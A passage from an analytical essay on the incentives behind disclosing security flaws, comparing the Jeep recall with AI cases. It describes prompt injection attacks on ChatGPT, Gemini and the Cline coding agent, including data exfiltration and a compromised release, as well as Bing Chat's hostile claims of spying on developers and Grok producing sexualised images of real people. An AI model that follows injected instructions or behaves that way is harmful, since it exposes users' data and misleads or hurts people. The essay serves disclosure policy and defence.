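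Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much this mattered. By its own terms, the settlement is the whole agreement between the two sides, so Fiat Chrysler did not formally trade a recall for a lower fine. The company might have agreed to the recall anyway, because the update was ready and cheap to distribute. Still, the dispute helps explain why a company that denied any defect accepted a recall two days after NHTSA asked for one. A carmaker with the same flaw and a clean record might have resisted the recall longer.

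### What investors do

A flaw can also cost its maker money by lowering the company's share price. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal's 2007 paper, *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, examined 147 announcements of software flaws and compared each vendor's share price with what the movement of the wider market would have predicted. The vendor lost about 0.6% of its value on average. For a company worth $50 billion, that would be $300 million, far more than most patches cost.

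The fall was larger for severe flaws, for small vendors, in competitive markets, and when the vendor had no patch ready at the announcement. The last result fits the idea that a publication deadline works as a threat, because a vendor that finishes its patch in time can expect to lose less.

But the study doesn't show that vendors who lost more value repaired their products faster. A loss to shareholders may also matter little to the managers who assign engineers, especially if they expect the price to recover. The announcements came from newspapers and industry sources such as CERT/CC in the years before the study, when investors were less used to hearing about software flaws, so the same announcement might hardly move a share price today.

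Fiat Chrysler's American shares closed 2.5% lower on the day it announced the recall, according to Insurance Journal's *Fiat Chrysler Recall Highlights Cyber Risks of Connected Cars, Telematics* (2015). That figure isn't adjusted for the wider market, and one day's trading in one company is very weak evidence. A student thesis, *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), found no statistically significant average effect across 201 American car recalls. Investors may have given Fiat Chrysler a reason to avoid bad news, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about its regulator.

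### The owners who sued

Owners of the recalled cars also sued Fiat Chrysler and Harman, the radio's supplier, in *Flynn v. FCA*. They argued that they would have paid less for their cars, or not bought them, if they had known about the flaw. In 2018 a judge allowed the case to proceed on behalf of buyers in Illinois, Michigan and Missouri, about 220,000 drivers according to Faegre Drinker's *Theoretical Injury Won't Hack It*.

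Staci Yandle, the second judge on the case, dismissed the owners' lawsuit in March 2020 because they hadn't shown the actual injury a federal court requires for standing. In her order, *Flynn et al v. FCA US LLC et al* (Yandle, 2020), she pointed out that the only known hack was the one two experts had staged. The owners' experts had estimated the loss by asking consumers to choose between car features in a survey and subtracting the result from the price of each car. But nobody had shown that the cars' resale values had fallen, and none of the named owners had sold a car at a loss or refused to drive one. Yandle also doubted that the radio was defective, since the owners' own expert accepted that a vulnerability doesn't by itself make a product defective.

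An appeal court upheld the dismissal in July 2022 because the owners had relied on allegations when they needed evidence that they had overpaid, according to Justia's summary, *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022). The Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2022) reports that the court corrected Yandle's ruling to a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction. The courts therefore never ruled on whether the flaw was a defect, and NHTSA never had to either.

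The company paid its lawyers for seven years, but the case ended without an award to the owners. Liability may still have played a part in the recall, because the company couldn't have known in July 2015 that it would win. The first judge refused to dismiss the case, and American courts had let owners sue over airbags that might go off by accident, after airbags in other cars had done so. A free repair also makes it harder for owners to show a loss. Fear of lawsuits may therefore have been a reason both to agree to a recall and to insist that there was no defect.

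The outcome is reassuring for AI developers, because a customer whose assistant could have leaked her messages, but didn't, would face the same obstacle in an American federal court. Recent rulings on other products support this. In July 2026 another appeal court held that owners of a gun that might misfire can't sue unless the defect shows itself, according to Covington's *Inside Class Actions*. Covington's *Overpayment Claims Don't Always Fly* (2026) describes an April ruling in which a third appeal court stressed the limits of overpayment claims in a case about airline tickets.

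### A leak with no victim

Most published AI flaws are hard for outsiders to picture. Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT send a user's past conversations to a stranger. He tested this responsibly, by having ChatGPT send his own conversations to himself, but that left journalists with no victim to interview. A real victim might never find out, since the stolen conversations would still be in their account.

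Frequent reports may also make people less alarmed by each new leak, but none of the disclosure studies described so far tested this, and one car case suggests the reverse. GM changed its servers within hours of the news about its phone app, perhaps because the Jeep article nine days earlier had made such flaws seem more urgent.

Business customers could put pressure on developers even though the public doesn't. A bank that gives an assistant access to its files has a security team that can read Rehberger's posts, and its contract is large enough that the developer would care about losing it. Changing supplier is also easier than changing cars, since many coding tools let users choose between models from several companies. In Telang and Wattal's data, vendors in competitive markets lost more market value when a flaw was disclosed.

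However, customers can punish a developer by leaving only if a rival is safer. That threat is credible when the flaw is in one company's settings, such as Codex's suggested list of websites, but much weaker for prompt injection in general, because rivals share the weakness. Customers would need a comparison of how well products resist injections, like the one the Gender Shades study provided for face-analysis services. They also need to know that a product has a flaw, but the makers of the email agents that Wu and colleagues tested remain unnamed.

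### Product liability in Europe

The EU is about to make some of these costs harder to avoid. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on the maker's own servers. It covers products put on the market after that date. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can take security requirements into account, and a maker can be liable for failing to supply a security update. If a criminal exploits the defect, the maker still owes the victim just as much.

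The directive wouldn't have helped the Jeep owners, because it requires damage. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and the loss or corruption of data, but not data or property used only for work. If a hidden instruction caused an AI agent to delete someone's family photographs, that person could have a claim. They probably couldn't claim if the agent leaked their private messages, because the directive doesn't cover a breach of privacy alone, although they might get compensation under data protection law. Businesses can't claim under the directive and have to rely on their contracts.

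The new rules therefore don't cover much of what researchers have demonstrated, because many published injections leak data. The rules may matter more as agents gain control of things that can break. Under the rules, a victim could also cite a published report as evidence that the developer knew about the flaw and didn't fix it.

### Bing Chat and Grok

Publicity has occasionally changed an AI product within days. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to a limited group of users. Just over a week later, Prakash (2023) reported that the chatbot was responding with apparent anger and fear and had told a journalist it felt betrayed. According to *Bing Unbound*, it also claimed to have spied on its developers through their webcams, and it told a New York Times reporter that he didn't love his wife.

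On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each and 50 a day. The press coverage was probably one reason, but Microsoft had already written in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. The limit also had little effect on most users, since Microsoft said when it introduced the cap that the vast majority found their answers within five questions. The cap was a mitigation, and Microsoft relaxed it to six questions the following Tuesday, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reports, and to ten in March, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*.

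The Grok case was far more serious. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. Users were getting it to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. The company first responded to journalists with "legacy media lies", according to the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). It then restricted image editing in early January 2026 and announced a broader block on 14 January. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) notes that the broader block applied to every user on X, including those who paid. DW quotes the company as saying it would also block users from generating such images wherever they were illegal.

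Publicity wasn't the only pressure on xAI here either. Some governments had already banned Grok or issued warnings, and California announced an investigation on the day of the broader block. The people in the photographs often weren't xAI's customers, so they couldn't hurt the company by cancelling a subscription, but governments could hurt it by shutting it out of their countries.

The table compares these cases with the Jeep and two of the flaws that Rehberger published.

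| Case | What outsiders could see | What the maker stood to lose | First known change after publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep | A car losing power on a motorway | The goodwill of the regulator about to supervise it | Two days |
| Bing Chat | Hostile replies, printed in newspapers | The reputation of a new product | Days |
| Grok | Sexualised images of real people | Access to some countries | Weeks |
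| ChatGPT, leak of past chats | A researcher's test on his own account | Nothing obvious | Up to five months |
| Gemini, invisible instructions | Nothing without a technical explanation | Nothing obvious | None in four months |

These cases fit the idea that developers act faster when the harm is public and hurts the developer. But Bing Chat and Grok are well known partly because the companies reacted, and there may be equally visible failures that companies did not act on. Ease of repair could also explain some of the difference in speed, since Microsoft and xAI only had to restrict a feature, whereas the root cause of the ChatGPT leak kept coming back.

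Neither case involved a conventional security flaw. Bing's chatbot became hostile to people who just kept talking to it, and Grok carried out requests that its maker hadn't blocked. Anyone could judge the replies and images without an expert's help. But a prompt injection often transfers data invisibly, so a journalist has to trust an expert that it happened. The closest equivalent to the Jeep drive would be a reporter watching an AI assistant empty his inbox.

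Even in Grok's case, the quick response was incomplete. TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that users could easily get around the new block. Journalists could check the company's claim themselves because the images were so recognisable, but few people can check a developer's claim to have fixed an injection flaw.

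## What publication costs, and how its form changes the cost

A faster fix can still be a bad bargain if attackers get more out of the publication than users do. The usual argument for publicising a flaw rests on four premises:

1. The maker won't fix the flaw otherwise.
2. Publicity will change the maker's mind.
3. Users can protect themselves until the fix arrives.
4. Attackers gain less from the publication than users do.

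The first two are often true of makers that ignore private reports. The other two depend much more on what the researcher publishes.

### Five weeks of silence and a thirty-minute fix

On 1 January 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan privately told the makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, about a prompt injection flaw that could expose the credentials they used to publish their software. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reports that Khan tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February and got no answer, and that Cline removed the vulnerable component about 30 minutes after he published on 9 February. Few cases show the effect of publicity so clearly, because Khan had given Cline the same information 39 days earlier.

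But by then someone had already used the flaw. Khan had tested the attack on a public copy of Cline's project, and an unknown person apparently found the test and copied it on 28 January. Cline's hurried clean-up also missed one credential. On 17 February the intruder released an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, and for eight hours anyone who installed it also got a second AI agent. That agent was a legitimate program, but a criminal could have added something much worse. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter making a point.

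The attack began while Khan was still waiting for a reply, so his article didn't cause it. If he had published on 1 January, Cline might have fixed the flaw before the attack. But he couldn't have known that, and a more private test would also have avoided the problem.

Project Zero's record suggests that most makers will fix a flaw before it is published if they know a deadline is coming. Publication also doesn't always bring a quick fix, since Google left its invisible-text weakness open for months after Rehberger's post.

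Childs (2024), in *Uncoordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, is more pessimistic about private reports. He works for the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them to makers. In May 2024 it told Microsoft about a flaw that attackers were already using, and the July update that fixed it came as a surprise. Childs says that makers typically move fast once a flaw is public, and that researchers who get no cooperation will be tempted to publish everything. He gives no figures, but he deals with many makers in his job.

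### A warning that users can't act on

Jeep owners could install an update, and a company can disconnect an AI agent from its email until the maker fixes a flaw. Other users can do neither. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, imagine researchers who find a flaw in a life-extending implant after its maker has gone bankrupt. In this scenario, nobody can repair the device and nobody will attack it. Publication could only frighten the patients, some of whom might have the implant removed. But the patients arguably have a right to know about a flaw in a device in their bodies.

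Real researchers can't be sure attackers will stay away, so they have a better reason to warn people. But the example is useful for checking the third premise. A researcher who plans to publish before a fix exists should be able to name something users can do about the flaw.

Users also differ in how well they can respond to a disclosed flaw. A bank's security team might disconnect a vulnerable AI assistant the day the flaw is published, while someone using it at home may never hear of the flaw. In an article for LSE, Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra warn that poorer or less sophisticated people may bear more of the burden of disclosure.

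### What attackers do with the information

Ransbotham and Mitra's own research is some of the best evidence on the fourth premise. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detectors at 960 firms to compare flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws reported first to the maker or to security companies. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread to more of the potential targets, but the total number of attacks was about the same because they also ended sooner.

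The two researchers infer that full disclosure got defences in place faster, since attackers abandon attacks that no longer work. This is plausible, but the alerts record attacks, not repairs. They also found that full disclosure helped attackers more when many flaws came out and security staff were busy. That is a reason not to release a large batch of unfixed flaws in one month.

Attackers also exploit flaws that haven't been published. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks on unpublished flaws increased slowly until publication, then fell rapidly. Attacks spiked when a maker patched a flaw that the public didn't know about, presumably because attackers could work out the flaw from the patch. A quiet fix to installed software may therefore still reveal the flaw to attackers.

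More recent figures are consistent with this. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that attackers now start using a flaw an average of seven days before its patch comes out. In 2018 the average was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These averages cover only flaws that attackers used, so they don't show how many privately reported flaws stay private.

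Working attack code seems to be the riskiest thing to publish. Kenna and Cyentia found that attackers began exploiting flaws weeks or months earlier when the code came out before the patch. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that decoy machines recorded attacks on one company's product within six days of the release of attack code for it.

### Prompt injections on the open web

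Many published prompt injections are just text, so criminals could copy them even more easily than attack code. Two measurements from early 2026 showed little sign of such copying on the public web.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses archived in October 2025 and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. It found about 3,300 more through two services that scan machines connected to the internet. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total, and the most common one only told an AI system to return random numbers. Roughly 4,000 injections tried to stop AI systems from using a site's content, and about 1,500 tried to improve or damage somebody's reputation.

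Most of these injections would also fail. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that smaller models reading a page as plain text complied with injections most often, at 8%. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models could see the page's structure.

Google ran a similar search specifically for malicious injections, which rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google doesn't give the starting number. It found no significant number of advanced attacks, including the data-stealing ones that researchers had published in 2025. Rehberger's series appeared in August of that year, so criminals don't seem to have copied it widely onto websites in the following six months. However, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several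 sites and suspected organised tooling.

Both searches relied on known phrases, so they could have missed new wording. Neither covered private email, where an attack on a particular company would probably arrive. The data are also most of a year old, and Google expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. The fourth premise therefore seemed fairly safe to assume for published injections in early 2026, although the intrusion at Cline had already shown that one reader can be enough for an attack to happen.

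### The highway and the how-to

Research can also harm people before anyone publishes it. The day after the Jeep article appeared, *Wired Jeep hack* (Hackett, 2015) collected complaints that the team had tested the attack in traffic on a public highway. One viewer had apparently called the police. The security researcher Robert Graham defended the test, arguing that the risk was small and the benefits very large. Hackett thought that the findings mattered more than the stunt, but that the team could have used an empty car park or a test track.

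Hackett seems right. Even if the risk was small, the other drivers hadn't agreed to it, and showing that a Jeep could lose power didn't require them. The traffic made the story more frightening, so a test track might have produced a little less pressure. But none of NHTSA's stated reasons for seeing an unreasonable risk depended on where the test took place.

AI researchers can usually avoid this problem by attacking their own accounts, as Rehberger did with ChatGPT, but they also have to keep the test private, which Khan didn't do.

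Fiat Chrysler objected to the "how-to information" that Miller and Valasek planned to release in August. The researchers replied that other people needed to work on the problem and would need the details to do so. Hall and colleagues argue more generally that designers of other products can learn from a published attack what to avoid. They add that a good paper should also offer insight or defences, and that security researchers generally prefer to release information in stages.

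The company's complaint about the researchers' timing had some merit, since most of the recalled cars were still unrepaired in August. But the company had known about the open port for eighteen months, which weakens the complaint. The researchers could have shared the details with other carmakers in August and published them later. However, deployment took at least a year, and independent researchers would have had nothing to work with in the meantime.

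Project Zero chose a shorter delay, publishing technical details 30 days after a fix. Willis (2021) wrote that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks, but that the team had listened to concerns about opportunistic attacks.

### When the researcher doesn't know the company

Kohno and colleagues also wrote a series of hypothetical cases about whom to tell first about a flaw. In these cases, a company needs six months to produce a patch once it starts work. Attackers will find the flaw themselves and strike after a year, or three months after publication if that is sooner. The company has ten million users, and in each month of exposure attackers steal from 15% of them, taking a quarter of each victim's retirement savings.

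If the company takes private reports seriously, the researchers should tell it first, because the patch will be ready long before the attackers are. In a second version, the company sues researchers and acts only under public pressure. A private report then leads to a lawsuit that blocks publication for at least three years, and the company starts work on a patch only when the attacks begin. In a third version, the researchers don't know which kind of company they have found, only that other companies in its industry ignore private reports and sue.

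The table shows how long users are exposed. The first two rows follow from the published scenarios, and the third adds an option those scenarios leave out.

| Researchers' choice | Company that acts on private reports | Company that acts only under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the company and wait for a patch | 0 months | 6 months |
| Publish at once | 3 months | 3 months |
| Tell the company, publish after 3 months regardless | 0 months | 3 months |

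Suppose the researchers have only the first two options and think the company is the bad kind with probability p. Waiting exposes users for 6p months on average, and publishing at once exposes them for three months. Publishing at once is better only if p is more than a half. A bad reputation in the industry might justify that much suspicion, but a vague feeling that companies don't care about security wouldn't.

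The threshold rises if attackers might never find the flaw. If they have a 60% chance of finding it, the expected loss from waiting is 3.6p months, and the researchers would have to be at least 83% sure that the company is bad to justify publishing. If the chance is below 50%, waiting is always better.

The deadline does at least as well as either alternative with both kinds of company, so the researchers don't need to guess which kind they are dealing with. A responsible company has its patch ready just as attackers finish preparing, and with an irresponsible one the outcome is no worse than if the researchers had published immediately. This result depends on the invented numbers. If attackers needed only a week after publication, a three-month deadline would be dangerous even with a responsible company. The result also requires that the company can't stop publication in court.

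Researchers may not judge p fairly either. In another version of the scenario, a doctoral student can't graduate if a lawsuit blocks the paper, which gives the student a strong motive to assume the worst about the company.

### Pressure without a recipe

Researchers can choose how much to reveal as well as when. The ratings below are judgements based on the cases so far, not measurements.

| Form of publication | Pressure on the maker | Help to attackers |
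|---|---|---|
| Full details at once | High if people notice | High until users have a fix |
| Effect shown without the method | High if the public understands the harm | Low |
| Private report with a fixed deadline | High if the finder is known to keep deadlines | None before the deadline, high after it if there is no fix |
| Early notice that a report exists | Low | Very low |
| Notice to a regulator | High if the regulator can order a remedy | None unless it leaks |
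| Pooled results for several products | Moderate if customers can switch | Low |

Google Project Zero added the early notice to its deadline in 2025 as a trial. The Record reports that the first notices covered six flaws, including two in Microsoft Windows and one in a Dolby decoder. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Project Zero listed new reports to Apple with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

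This form would suit prompt injection well. Attackers learn almost nothing from a notice that someone has reported an injection in an AI assistant, because they already assume that most assistants have the weakness. Customers would learn when the maker found out, a date missing from most public records. With a notice in January, Cline's users would have known that the company had an unanswered report, but not what to do about it. A notice about an unusual flaw in a small product could also show attackers where to look.

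Few authorities can yet order an AI developer to fix a flaw, so notifying a regulator would mainly put the report on record.

### Bargury's case against reporting every injection

Michael Bargury, who investigated the Cline attack, thinks private reporting is the wrong model for most prompt injections. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that blocking one prompt barely protects users, because somebody will find another, often on the same day. When a maker announces a fix, customers relax even though the agent is about as easy to hijack as before. He regards the risk as a design choice, because letting an agent do more for its user also lets an attacker do more with it. He argues that customers need to see demonstrations to judge whether they accept that choice.

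Bargury would treat prompt injections like malware. Security companies share each new virus quickly, usually as a digital fingerprint that other companies can block, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft and waiting for a patch. Nobody claims that this fixes malware. He would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which its maker can correct.

His argument about wording is convincing, because if a developer can only block the reported sentence, 90 days of secrecy does little to protect users. But his comparison with malware is weaker. A fingerprint lets defenders recognise a virus without giving anyone a copy, whereas a published prompt is the attack itself, and a fingerprint of the prompt fails as soon as someone rewords it.

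It can also be hard to tell in advance whether an injection exposes a correctable mistake, because researchers outside the company often can't see enough of the system's design. Khan's injection did expose one. Cline had let an agent that read messages from strangers run where it could reach valuable credentials, and Cline could remove that arrangement. The Claude Code flaw that Anthropic fixed in 11 days was also a correctable mistake.

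A reasonable compromise would be for researchers to report privately any injection that gets an agent to do something it should never have been able to do, and to publish only combined results for the rest. They could test many prompts against several products and publish each product's failure rate, while giving the prompts only to developers. Customers could then compare products and put pressure on the developers of the worst ones, and developers couldn't lower their failure rate much by blocking one prompt. The published rates would also credit developers for the real gains in resistance that Bargury's "can't be fixed" leaves out.

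### Whether the researcher is allowed to publish

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a company only if the researcher can publish when it passes. Volkswagen's injunction delayed the immobiliser paper by two years, and a researcher without a university's lawyers might have given up.

US copyright law adds another risk for researchers because it prohibits bypassing the digital locks on software, even on devices they own. In October 2015, three months after the Jeep recall, the Librarian of Congress approved an exemption for good-faith security research on vehicles. It took effect a year later, so it didn't cover Miller and Valasek's work. It also required a controlled environment designed to avoid harm to the public, which excluded tests on busy highways. The Librarian dropped the word "controlled" in 2018 but kept the requirement to avoid harm.

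AI researchers asked for a separate exemption for testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour, and the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. The main reason was that developers were restricting this research through their terms of service and by closing accounts, rather than through copyright law, and a copyright exemption can't prevent that. The general exemption for security research remained, so someone looking for a conventional security flaw in an AI product may have more protection than someone studying what the model will say.

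That leaves AI researchers relying largely on promises from developers. Hall and colleagues noted in 2025 that these researchers remained at risk because policies were unclear and inconsistent. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. But adoption is voluntary, and developers that are more likely to sue have less reason to adopt it.

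A promise not to sue over testing may also do little to speed up fixes if the same programme forbids publication without the company's consent. Researchers could test without being sued, but a developer that ignored their report would face no publication deadline. To keep pressure on the developer, a safe harbour would have to protect publication after a fixed period as well as the test itself.
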